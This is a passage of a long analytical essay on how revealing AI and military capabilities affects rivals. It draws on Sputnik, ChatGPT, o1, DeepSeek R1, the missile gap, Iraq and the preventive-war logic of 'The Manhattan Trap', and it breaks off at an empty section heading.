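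The United States would plausibly have built spy satellites without Sputnik, since the Air Force was already developing them, but it is much less plausible that it would have created NASA. In February 1958 Eisenhower still wanted to leave all space work with the military. He changed his mind on the advice of Killian and other scientists whom he had brought into the White House because of Sputnik. At the time, senators were also making their own proposals for a space agency.

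### How frightened Americans were

Polls from the time do not show widespread panic. *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), a seminar record from the International Affairs Seminars of Washington, reports the results of several. In an Opinion Research Corporation poll, 46% thought the United States was at least level with the Soviet Union, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 13% thought it had fallen dangerously behind. In Minnesota, 65% thought the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days of the Soviet one. Another survey found that 95% of Americans had heard of Sputnik but 40% had dismissed it without serious thought.

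In a Gallup poll cited by American Heritage, half of Americans said the Soviets were in the lead. That is consistent with the Opinion Research Corporation's poll, in which 49% thought the United States was behind and nearly three-quarters of that group expected it to catch up.

The seminar concluded that any trauma had occurred in Washington, where officials mistook newspaper excitement for the public mood. Many of those sounding the alarm had something to gain. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, began planning an investigation on the night of the launch, according to an aide. Time's *The Race to Come* pointed out that the Congress now accusing Eisenhower of skimping on defence had cut the defence budget by about $2 billion against his wishes. Von Braun, whose proposal had lost to Vanguard, told the incoming Secretary of Defense that he could launch a satellite in sixty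 days. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski blames politicians and journalists for creating the crisis, and thinks the defence industry and scientists joined in partly to win contracts and grants.

People with a motive to raise the alarm could still be sincere. The Gaither Committee wrote its report for the president, not for voters, and the report was as frightening as anything in the newspapers. In *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space*, Wilkinson found that some people who wrote to newspapers and magazines were genuinely worried, while others defended Eisenhower. Many Americans seem to have felt a mild unease, which people with a public platform made sound like terror.

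Politicians' beliefs about public fear affected the budget more than the public's actual feelings did. On 7 November Eisenhower told the National Security Council he had just heard that fear had pervaded the population. Payne (1994), in *Public opinion and external threats*, reports that Eisenhower privately admitted that at least two-thirds of one request for extra money was meant to calm public fears rather than meet a security need. If this was the January request, at least $840 million of it had no military purpose in Eisenhower's view.

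### Publicity as distinct from information

The months before Sputnik allow a rough comparison between warning a government privately and demonstrating a capability publicly. Until October 1957, the CIA gave its warnings in secret to the president and a few senior members of Congress. The government did not speed up the Vanguard satellite programme, and Congress cut defence spending.

On 26 August the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile. The missile was more important militarily than a satellite, but people could choose not to believe the announcement. The CIA could neither confirm nor deny it, and there was no uproar like the one over Sputnik in October.

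Nobody had to take Moscow's word that Sputnik was in orbit, because astronomers could track it and radio operators could hear it. Two months later, only about 4% of Americans had seen either of the first two Sputniks, but people knew that others had. The Soviets still had to announce the launch for Americans to notice it. According to NASA, Sputnik had crossed the United States twice, undetected, before Radio Moscow reported it.

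Publicity can force a government to act even when officials learn nothing new, because senators can campaign more easily on something every voter has heard of than on a secret briefing. At Eisenhower's press conference on 9 October, the first reporter to speak asked him what "we" were going to do about Sputnik. The next day, Vice President Nixon warned the National Security Council that Congress would insist on examining the missile programme in detail. Anyone with an unfunded project could now present it as a response to the satellite.

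Suppose Khrushchev had instead told Eisenhower privately that he was about to launch a satellite. Eisenhower would have learned the date, and perhaps the weight, and could have continued with Vanguard. Telling a rival government privately avoids much of the domestic pressure that a public feat creates. Officials who find the news alarming could still respond, as the secret lobbying for the hydrogen bomb in 1949 showed. The news may also leak. The Washington Post published a summary of the secret Gaither Report in December 1957, weeks after Eisenhower received it.

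Eisenhower later wrote that he also could not reassure the public without disclosing secrets. Allen Dulles advised him to reveal that American planes could photograph the Soviet Union, but he refused in order to protect the flights, and his critics went on warning of a "missile gap". The government was secretive about its own missiles too. Clifford Furnas, a former defence official, told a House subcommittee that this had been unnecessary and that Americans would have had more confidence if they had known more. The Defense Department began to release some test results. It is uncertain how much such disclosures would have helped in October, since Eisenhower's truthful statement that satellites and missiles were separate programmes had little effect.

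### The precedent for spy satellites

Sputnik also helped the United States. Eisenhower wanted satellites that could photograph the Soviet Union, but no government knew whether other countries would accept a foreign satellite passing overhead. Sputnik flew over nearly every country, and none protested. On 8 October Quarles told Eisenhower that the Russians had unintentionally "done us a good turn". The United States was already developing a secret spy satellite, CORONA, according to PBS's *Sputnik's Impact on America*.

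The writer T. A. Heppenheimer, whose argument American Heritage summarises, thinks an American satellite might have provoked a confrontation with Moscow if it had gone first. That seems doubtful for a research satellite like Vanguard, because the Soviet Union had announced plans to launch its own. Vanguard would probably have set much the same precedent a few months later, though the Soviet Union could hardly object to a practice it had started itself. In any case, Sputnik won Soviet leaders a great deal of prestige but also helped their rival, by making it easier for the Americans to photograph Soviet missile sites.

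Another benefit, according to Wang, was that Eisenhower used the alarm to bring moderate scientists into the White House, and they supported talks on a nuclear test ban, which led to a limited treaty in 1963. A different president might have listened to Edward Teller, who called Sputnik a worse defeat than Pearl Harbor and wanted many more nuclear weapons. *The Real Sputnik Story* (Begley, 2007) quotes the historian Walter McDougall, who rejects the idea that America needs "another Sputnik" to make it compete and calls the original response ill-conceived.

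### What makes a "Sputnik moment"

In 2011 President Obama called the economic challenge from countries such as China and India "our generation's Sputnik moment", and commentators have since used the phrase for AI systems including AlphaGo and DeepSeek's R1. If it means that one country's success will mobilise another as Sputnik did, at least three things have to be true:

1. The success is a visible feat that outsiders can check.
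2. It surprises the public, or politicians believe that it does.
3. The rival has spare capacity with which to respond.

The missile test of August 1957 did not meet the first condition. Sputnik met the second only in its weaker form, because Gallup found that just half of Americans were surprised. It clearly met the third, since von Braun's rocket had been ready for a year and his team launched Explorer 1 only 84 days after receiving its orders. The United States also produced about half of the world's output in the 1950s, and Republicans and Democrats broadly agreed that the country needed to compete with the Soviet Union.

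Obama's comparison does poorly on this test. China and India rose gradually, without a single feat like Sputnik. By the 2010s the American share of world output had fallen below a quarter, and Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how much the government should spend on science and clean energy. Obama had conceded in 2009 that there would be "no single Sputnik moment" to end the country's dependence on fossil fuels.

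A disclosure that fails the test may still speed up a rival in another way. Stalin greatly expanded his atomic programme after Hiroshima without any pressure from voters. Spare capacity matters under any government, but public surprise matters mainly where politicians answer to voters.

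## ChatGPT and other AI releases that rivals answered

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that ran on an updated version of a model from 2020. The chatbot's success surprised the company, as Sputnik's had surprised the Kremlin. Some employees had expected people to find it boring, according to a New York Times column by Kevin Roose that the blogger Tony (2023) reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* Two months after its release, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users, and Google, Microsoft and Baidu were preparing their own chatbots.

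### What ChatGPT revealed

Little of the technology behind ChatGPT was new to OpenAI's competitors. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design used in nearly all large language models, in 2017. In early 2022 OpenAI had described how it used people's rankings of answers to train models to follow instructions. Its business customers were already using GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Google had LaMDA, a conversational model fluent enough that one of the company's engineers called it sentient. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recalled in a 2026 podcast reported by NDTV that a couple of other companies could see how powerful these models were.

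Before ChatGPT, OpenAI's rivals didn't know how many people wanted to use a chatbot. Meta's BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier, and Meta had withdrawn another model, Galactica, after three days. ChatGPT gave rivals a demand signal, meaning evidence of how much people want a capability, as distinct from whether anyone can build it or who is ahead. A demand signal makes winning look more valuable, as Hiroshima probably did for Stalin, but leaves the odds of winning about the same.

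Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was wary of publicising this demand. When a colleague tweeted in December that ChatGPT had two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet. People who knew Altman's views told Roose that he feared a regulatory backlash and inflated expectations, but they did not mention rivals.

The news also changed what Google stood to lose by waiting. Suppose a chatbot would earn Google 50 but draw away search advertising worth 80. Google would do better not to release it. But if a competitor's chatbot is going to take the 80 anyway, Google gains 50 by launching its own. Grant and Metz, who first reported Google's alarm in the New York Times, described this fear that chatbots could upend or replace the search engine.

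### Who changed their plans

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| December 2022 | The press reports a "code red" at Google |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion in OpenAI |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces its chatbot, Bard |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft unveils a version of its search engine, Bing, that uses an OpenAI model |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, and Anthropic releases Claude |
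| 16 March 2023 | Baidu presents Ernie Bot |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to users in the United States and Britain |

Google's response is the clearest case of a rival changing course. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved some teams to AI products, according to Business Insider's *Google's management has reportedly issued a 'code red' amid the rising popularity* (2022). Fortune (2023) noted that Pichai later said he had not used the phrase "code red" himself, but did not deny that someone had. Google's chatbot, Bard, ran on LaMDA, a model the company already had, so in the short term ChatGPT changed what Google was willing to release rather than what it could build. The launch was hurried. Google's advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

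Microsoft was OpenAI's partner, not its rival, and had invested $1 billion in it in 2019. GPT-4 was nearly ready when ChatGPT came out, so Microsoft would probably have put an OpenAI model into Bing at about this time anyway, but ChatGPT's popularity made the launch a much bigger event. Microsoft also meant to provoke a response. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

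Baidu had been developing its Ernie language models since 2019, but it prepared a public chatbot only after ChatGPT had become famous. When it presented the chatbot in March 2023, it showed recorded demonstrations instead of live ones, and its share price fell.

OpenAI had planned to release chatbots alongside GPT-4 in early 2023, so its decision to release ChatGPT early did not cause the whole boom that followed. If ChatGPT had not come first, Google would have faced much the same shock in March. Google opened Bard 111 days after ChatGPT's release. The same delay after GPT-4 would have put Bard's opening in early July, so the early release may have brought Google's response forward by three or four months.

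The hurry also affected safety work. Google created a "green lane" to speed products through its internal reviews. Sarah Myers West, who runs the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, called the competition a race to the bottom and worried that companies were releasing products before anyone fully understood how they behaved.

ChatGPT eventually brought in a competitor with far more money than OpenAI. By December 2025, Altman had declared a "code red" of his own over Google's Gemini 3 model. Goldman (2025) reports that Altman promised in a memo a new reasoning model within a week and said it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. In May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* reported that 900 million people regularly used Google's chatbot, more than double the figure a year earlier.

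### Anthropic's decision to wait

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and could have released a chatbot before OpenAI did, but it chose to use Claude for safety research instead. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explained the choice as part of a general caution about disclosure. The company did not usually publish research on improving capabilities, because it did not want to speed up progress, and it tried to be careful about demonstrating what its best models could do. It released Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

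In *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* (2024), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he held back the chatbot Claude in 2022 to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. The article estimates that the decision cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from CSET, Helen Toner's research centre at Georgetown University, treated this cost as informative. Toner, one of its authors, was also on OpenAI's board at the time. The report is about costly signals, which are statements or actions that the sender pays for, or will pay for if it breaks its word. It divides them into four kinds:

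- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs are part of the commitment from the start, like the cost of building a test facility.
- Installment costs fall due later, like the cost of years of inspections.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender may recover them over time.

The report classed Anthropic's delay as an installment cost, because the company went without revenue while it waited. Promises about safety are easy to make, but a company that cared only about profit would have had little reason to hold back the product. The report contrasted the delay with OpenAI's "system card" for GPT-4, a published account of the model's risks. Researchers found the card useful, but it was weaker evidence of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had already pushed competitors to cut corners.

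Restraint can reassure only rivals that know about it, however, and Anthropic did not publicly explain its delay until March 2023, when the race it had hoped to avoid was already under way. *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a Reuters investigation in Daily Sabah, cites four people who said that OpenAI heard a rumour in mid-November 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman then told his staff to release one as quickly as possible, and they did so in about two weeks. OpenAI had earlier considered releasing one in March 2023.

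Critics of Anthropic had suspected something like this for years. One estimated a roughly 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about an impressive demonstration of Claude. That is still speculation, but Reuters' sources support the narrower claim that word of Claude hurried the launch. They also said that OpenAI employees were already working on a "super-assistant" and that John Schulman, a co-founder, was working separately on a chat interface, so OpenAI did not need Anthropic to give it the idea. Roose reported two months after the launch that executives also wanted users' feedback to improve the next model.

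By holding Claude back, Anthropic probably still delayed the AI boom somewhat. If it had launched Claude in mid-2022, the boom might have begun a few months sooner, although a startup with about 50 employees might also have attracted less attention than OpenAI did. Amodei suspects that waiting was right but calls it "not totally clear-cut".

The rumour may have been worse than either full secrecy or a frank statement. Some of OpenAI's executives feared being upstaged by a rival that had decided not to launch. This is a small example of the first premise of the reassurance argument, that people left to guess will fear something worse than the truth. Telling OpenAI about the decision might have removed the reason to rush. But Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI on bad terms, and they were free to change their minds. Anthropic did not keep up its restraint of 2022. In March 2024 it released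 Claude 3, which by some measures was the most capable model available to the public.

### AlphaGo and China's plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. Many experts had expected such a win to take another decade. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. Two months later China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's Sputnik moment.

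The match against Lee Sedol is a more plausible influence on China's national AI strategy than the later match against Ke Jie. The two months after Ke Jie's match were very little time to write a national strategy, and China's premier had already named AI as a priority in his annual report in March 2017, before that match. The authorities also stopped Chinese websites from streaming it live, which suggests they were not trying to rouse the public with a foreign triumph. AlphaGo was a visible and surprising feat, and China had ample money and engineers, but the government also had other reasons to act, including an existing push to modernise industry and the American government's own reports on AI in October 2016.

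The effect on engineers is easier to see. DeepMind published AlphaGo's methods in January 2016, and by March 2017 a program from the Chinese company Tencent had won a major computer Go tournament. Tencent had proof that a computer could play at this level and a description of how to do it, so we can't tell from its success how much the proof alone would have helped.

### A result with the reasoning hidden

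In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI published a chart showing that o1 scored higher on a mathematics contest when it reasoned for longer and when it was trained with more reinforcement learning. But it hid the raw text of the reasoning and showed users only a summary, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Competitors learned that longer reasoning improves results and roughly what kind of training produces it, but did not get examples of the raw reasoning to train on.

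Rivals released similar models quickly.

| Model | Developer | Release | Days after o1-preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

Some of these projects must have started before o1 appeared. DeepSeek had published its main reinforcement learning method in February 2024, and Google researchers had published work on giving models more computing time per question that August. Rumours also gave rivals a head start. Two days before the launch, The Information (2024) reported that OpenAI's reasoning model, then known as Strawberry, would arrive within two weeks.

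The better evidence concerns Anthropic. According to Daily Sabah, three people told Reuters that Amodei redirected researchers to reasoning models around late 2024, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. Anthropic was informed, well funded and already believed in AI, yet a rival's result changed what it worked on. Such a company may be sure of the general goal but unsure which of several approaches should get its computing power. OpenAI hid its models' reasoning text, which may have slowed imitators but did not stop them from matching the approach within months.

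### When the follower reveals

With DeepSeek's R1, Americans were the ones reacting to a foreign rival's release. R1 roughly equalled o1 on mathematics and programming tests, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company that most Americans had never heard of, published the model's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. The month before, DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of R1's underlying model cost only about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. On 27 January 2025 the chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and President Trump called DeepSeek's success a wake-up call for American industry.

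DeepSeek's release showed the leader that its lead was shorter than it had thought, as the Soviet atomic test had in 1949, although DeepSeek wanted its achievement to be widely known and Stalin did not.

Some of the American announcements that looked like responses to R1 were probably planned before it came out. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres, on 21 January, before the panic. OpenAI released its o3-mini model on 31 January, but it had said in December that the model would be out by about then. Altman did say that OpenAI would bring some releases forward, and in February the company began showing users a fuller version of o3-mini's reasoning. Investors had briefly feared that cheaper training would reduce the need for chips, but on 4 February Google's parent company said it would invest about $75 billion that year, up from about $53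 billion in 2024. It had probably settled most of that budget before R1 came out.

### Feasibility, position or demand

| Disclosure | Main signal | Clearest effect on a rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Feasibility | Tencent built a comparable program |
| Rumours of Claude, 2022 | Position | OpenAI launched a chatbot months early |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Demand | Google released a model it had been holding back |
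| o1, 2024 | Feasibility | Anthropic moved researchers to reasoning models |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Position | OpenAI promised to bring releases forward |

Rivals learned more than one thing from most of these disclosures. R1 also showed that a company could train a strong reasoning model cheaply, which encouraged smaller developers. ChatGPT showed Google that it was behind in products, if not in research. Companies have continued to change direction in response to signs of demand. After Anthropic released a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, in late 2025, OpenAI put more resources into its own, Codex.

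ChatGPT is therefore weaker evidence against publishing capabilities than it first appears. Google's managers knew about GPT-3.5 and LaMDA for months without declaring an emergency, and reacted only when millions of people began using a product. Reporting test scores for an unreleased model doesn't give the public a product to use, although a high score on a skill that businesses want, such as programming, also suggests demand. OpenAI's o1 is a better warning for a company deciding whether to publish such results, because OpenAI revealed which approach had worked and at least one capable rival changed direction.

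## Secrecy, worst-case estimates and preventive attack

A rival that learns of the leader's progress can work harder, as Google did after ChatGPT, or it can try to stop the leader. Preventive pressure is the incentive to attack or sabotage a rival before it grows too strong. People who favour disclosure argue that secrecy adds to this pressure, because a state that can't see what its rival is doing may imagine something worse than the truth and act on it.

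### Why planners assume the worst

The political scientist Robert Jervis described how a state's steps to protect itself can make other states feel less safe. Sarah Kreps applies his argument to AI in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). If a state can't tell whether a rival's new capability is meant for defence or attack, it assumes attack and arms itself, and the rival then does the same. Each may fear that waiting will leave it facing a stronger enemy. Kreps thinks AI is especially prone to this because outsiders can count missiles but can't easily see progress in code, data and private computing clusters.

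Assuming the worst is often sensible for a military planner, because underestimating an enemy may mean losing a war, while overestimating it wastes money.

A worried state has little reason to believe what a rival says about its own strength. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, explained that states exaggerate their strength to win concessions and hide it when revealing it would make them vulnerable. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan might have got a better offer by correcting the Russians, but they would not have believed a claim without an explanation, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. An AI project faces a similar difficulty if it wants to prove how capable its systems are without explaining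 how it built them.

### Why a coming shift in power tempts a state to attack

Fearon also showed that states can fight even when neither is hiding anything. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. State A has a 70% chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, so A can expect 60 from a war. Next year state B will have a new weapon, which will cut A's chance to 20%. B could then expect 70 from a war and would accept no less in a settlement. That would leave A with at most 30, so A does better by attacking now. Both would prefer a permanent settlement that gave A 70 and B 30 to war now, but B can't commit to honouring that settlement once B is stronger.

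In this example, A fears the bad bargain it will have to accept later, but does not expect B to attack. Telling A more about the weapon would not help, because A already knows everything.

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models states that choose whether to build up their power. If rivals can see that choice perfectly, peace prevails, because starting to build would provoke a preventive war. If a state can build in secret, it may try to finish a weapon before its rival finds out, and the rival, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence. This is a strong argument for transparency, but transparency keeps the peace here by deterring the project, which offers little reassurance to a leading AI project that wants to disclose its progress and continue. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would similarly deter any rival's bid for AI dominance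 by threatening to sabotage it.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that watches another's nuclear programme through imperfect intelligence and waits to attack until a weapon seems imminent. Because chance determines when the programme advances and when the watcher notices, the weapon may come as a surprise, or the watcher may start a war by mistake. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) found that war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and durable. Since a state acts on the shift it expects, it may fight to prevent one that would never have happened or fail to act before a real one.

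Uncertainty can also discourage a preventive attack. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities instead of foreseeing them. Shifts in power still cause some wars in this model, but fewer than in models where states foresee them. A state that is unsure whether it is about to fall behind has less reason to accept the certain losses of a war.

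### When disclosure prevents an attack and when it provokes one

Whether disclosure prevents or provokes an attack depends on what the rival believed beforehand. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the leader made a decisive breakthrough, but only 30 if it attacked to prevent the breakthrough. It attacks if it thinks the chance of an imminent breakthrough is above 30%. The true chance is either 10% or 80%, and only the leader knows which.

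If the rival thinks that four in seven such projects are at 10% and three are at 80%, its average estimate is 40%. If it thinks that six are at 10% and one is at 80%, the average is 20%.

| Rival's average estimate | If the leader keeps its progress secret | If the leader credibly discloses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | The rival always attacks | The rival attacks in three cases out of seven |
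| 20% | The rival never attacks | The rival attacks in one case out of seven |

When the average is 40%, disclosure protects every project that is really at 10% from attack. When the average is 20%, the rival would not have attacked anyway, so disclosure protects no project and exposes those at 80% to attack.

Jervis's point about worst-case thinking strengthens the case for disclosure. Suppose only one project in seven is at 80%, but frightened planners act as if three were. They would attack every secretive project, and disclosure would prevent six out of seven of those attacks.

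The rival's decision also depends on how much it would lose by attacking. If it would lose 60, perhaps because the leader has nuclear weapons, it needs an estimate above 60% to justify an attack. Under secrecy, the rival then goes by the average of 40% and doesn't attack, but under disclosure it still attacks the projects at 80%. A rival that faces terrible retaliation is unlikely to act on rumours, so the leader has less to gain by correcting them. If the rival would lose more than 80, it wouldn't attack any project in this example.

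### When silence looks guilty

The leader may not be free to choose secrecy, because when reassuring facts can be proved, rivals can take silence as evidence that the facts are not reassuring. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed this "unravelling" argument in 1981 for sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods.

Suppose five projects have chances of an imminent breakthrough of 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and each can prove its own figure with no effort or expense. If all five keep quiet, a rival assumes the average, 42%, for each. The three projects below that figure gain by proving theirs. The rival then assumes an average of 70% for the remaining two, so the project at 60% proves its figure as well. Only the project at 80% is still silent, so the rival can infer its figure.

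Unravelling stops early if some harmless projects cannot prove they are harmless. It can also stop if the proof would help a spy or an attacker (the transparency-security trade-off). The projects that stay silent may be in more danger than before. Suppose there are seven projects, six at 10% and one at 80%, and a rival attacks above 30%. If all seven are silent, their average is 20%, so the rival attacks none. If three harmless projects prove their figures, the average for the other four rises to 27.5%, and they are still safe. If a fourth does so, the average for the last three rises to 33%, and the rival attacks all three, although two are harmless.

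The argument also assumes that every project wants to look harmless. Governments sometimes want to look dangerous, as the Soviet Union did in the 1950s.

### The bomber and missile gaps

At a Moscow air show in July 1955, Soviet crews reportedly flew the same heavy bombers past spectators more than once to make the force look bigger. American analysts soon predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred such bombers by about 1960, and some predicted as many as 800. In 1956 Congress added about $900 million to the Air Force's budget. U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union that July and found far fewer bombers than analysts expected. The Soviet Union still had fewer than 200 in 1960.

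Missiles then replaced bombers as the main worry. In August 1958 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Khrushchev encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended in May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down one of the planes. In August the United States recovered the first film from a CORONA spy satellite, which had photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together.

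The new evidence took a year to settle the question. A June 1961 estimate still put the number of Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at 50 to 100. The revision of 21 September cut the figure to between 10 and 25, although Air Force intelligence held to about 50. The true number was probably about half a dozen.

Soviet secrecy led the Americans to overestimate the threat, as the reassurance argument predicts, but they responded by building more bombers and missiles, not by attacking. The bomber and missile gaps are therefore good evidence that secrecy can speed up an arms race, but weak evidence that it causes preventive war.

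Accurate information could also be dangerous. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Carl Kaysen, an aide to President Kennedy, wrote a plan for a limited surprise attack on the Soviet Union's long-range forces. The plan looked feasible only because those forces were so small. Kennedy never carried it out, but it shows why a weak state may not want to reassure a strong one by proving its weakness.

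### Gilpatric's speech and the Cuban crisis

The American government learned that it was far ahead of the Soviet Union and decided to say so publicly. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, told businessmen in Virginia that the United States could do as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviet Union could by striking first. He cited America's 600 heavy bombers and said the Iron Curtain was not so solid that Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value.

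Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had. He learned from the speech that the Americans knew it too and were willing to say so publicly, so his bluff had lost much of its value.

Gilpatric's speech was partly meant to make the Soviet Union more cautious over Berlin. It is hard to tell whether it did, because Khrushchev had dropped his deadline for a Berlin settlement four days earlier. The Soviet test of a giant hydrogen bomb on 30 October was not a reply to the speech, because Khrushchev had announced the test before Gilpatric spoke.

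The following May, Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Roger Hilsman, who headed intelligence at the State Department, later argued that the speech helped cause this decision. Once the Soviet leaders knew the Americans had seen through them, they needed a quick way to make up for their shortage of intercontinental missiles, and shorter-range missiles in Cuba could reach much of the United States.

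Other historians put more weight on Khrushchev's wish to protect Cuba, which American-backed exiles had invaded in April 1961, and on his anger at the American missiles in Turkey. Khrushchev could have had these motives as well as the one Hilsman proposed. But the Soviet Union would have been behind even if Gilpatric had not spoken, and the American build-up was public, so the speech probably made Khrushchev's problem more urgent but did not create it.

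Deep uncertainty only partly explains the Cuban missile crisis, which Kreps counts among the crises it caused between 1945 and 1962. By October 1962 both governments knew that the United States had many more long-range weapons than the Soviet Union. But they were unsure of each other's intentions, and Kennedy did not learn of the missiles in Cuba until American planes photographed them. Openness about the overall balance of weapons did not prevent the crisis and may have helped cause it.

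### The Soviet and Chinese bombs

The United States twice had a chance to attack a hostile nuclear programme before it produced a weapon. In June 1946 President Truman wrote a note to himself about building plenty of atomic bombs and dropping one on Stalin, but he did not attack the Soviet Union. Bas and Coe argue that this was partly because he expected the Soviets to need many more years to build a bomb. Others emphasise that the United States was unprepared for another war, or that American leaders thought such an attack immoral.

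If Bas and Coe are right, Truman's ignorance of Soviet progress helped keep the peace. He was like the rival whose average estimate is 20%. With accurate information in 1948, he would have known that a Soviet bomb was one year away, not five, and the case for an attack would have been stronger.

Some Americans still wanted a preventive war after the Soviet test of 1949, although it was too late to stop the first Soviet bomb. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the White House disowned the idea. The government's review of strategy, NSC 68, had rejected preventive war that spring.

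President Kennedy was so worried about a Chinese bomb that in July 1963 he instructed his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. American intelligence had thought in August that a test was unlikely before the end of the year, but China tested a bomb on 16 October.

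A more accurate date for the Chinese test would probably not have changed the decision not to attack. The Americans knew the bomb was coming and chose to live with it because they expected it to have little effect on the balance of power. A State Department study had concluded that the effect of a small Chinese arsenal would not justify the risks of an attack. Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced on 29 September that a test might come soon, which lessened the impact of the news.

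### Iraq's missing proof

Iraq is the clearest modern case of a state being attacked over weapons it did not have. After its defeat in 1991, it secretly destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons and kept too few records to prove it. American intelligence agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq still had such weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors returned in November, and Iraq gave the United Nations a declaration of about 12,000 pages, but it did not establish what had happened to the old weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles.

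The invasion of Iraq matches Debs and Monteiro's account of an attack without conclusive evidence. American officials treated the gaps in Iraq's records as signs of guilt, which also shows what can happen when a harmless state cannot prove that it is harmless.

Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, may have wanted some of this doubt. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the invasion, reported in 2004 that he had hoped to deter Iran by leaving it unsure what weapons he had. If so, the proof that would have reassured the United States would also have shown Iran that he was weak.

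The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer doubts that the ambiguity was so deliberate. In her account, Iraqi officials often hid things from inspectors against orders or out of fear, and each admission of an earlier lie made the next statement harder to believe. On either view, Iraq could not reassure the Americans by telling the truth by 2002. Some American leaders also wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons, so even good records might not have saved him.

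### "The Manhattan Trap"

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply the logic of preventive war to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. People who want the United States to race to build it usually assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that China understands this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument. They conclude that China would then have good reason to attack an American project before it finished, because a decisive advantage would include the power to disable China's nuclear deterrent. China might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited.

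They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of such a war:

- China does not understand what superintelligence would mean, in which case the United States has no need to race.
- The United States hides how close it is. Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely to work, because China could watch data centres, energy use, supply chains and researchers.
- China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning the race itself. The race must then be dangerously close, with no time to spare for safety.

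Spying makes the American project's position worse. The project gains little if China can keep up by stealing its research, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

Katzke and Futerman therefore recommend that both countries hold back. Their illustrative payoffs give each country 10 if neither races, 1 if both do, 2 if it races alone and 0 if it alone holds back. With these payoffs, a country does better to hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so even very imperfect inspection could be useful. But the result depends heavily on how much worse a race would be than mutual restraint. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, a country would need to think the other more likely than not to hold back.

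In this argument, evidence that nobody is building superintelligence reassures rivals. A project that published excellent test scores while it continued to build would give them evidence that somebody is building it.

### An accurate account of a large lead

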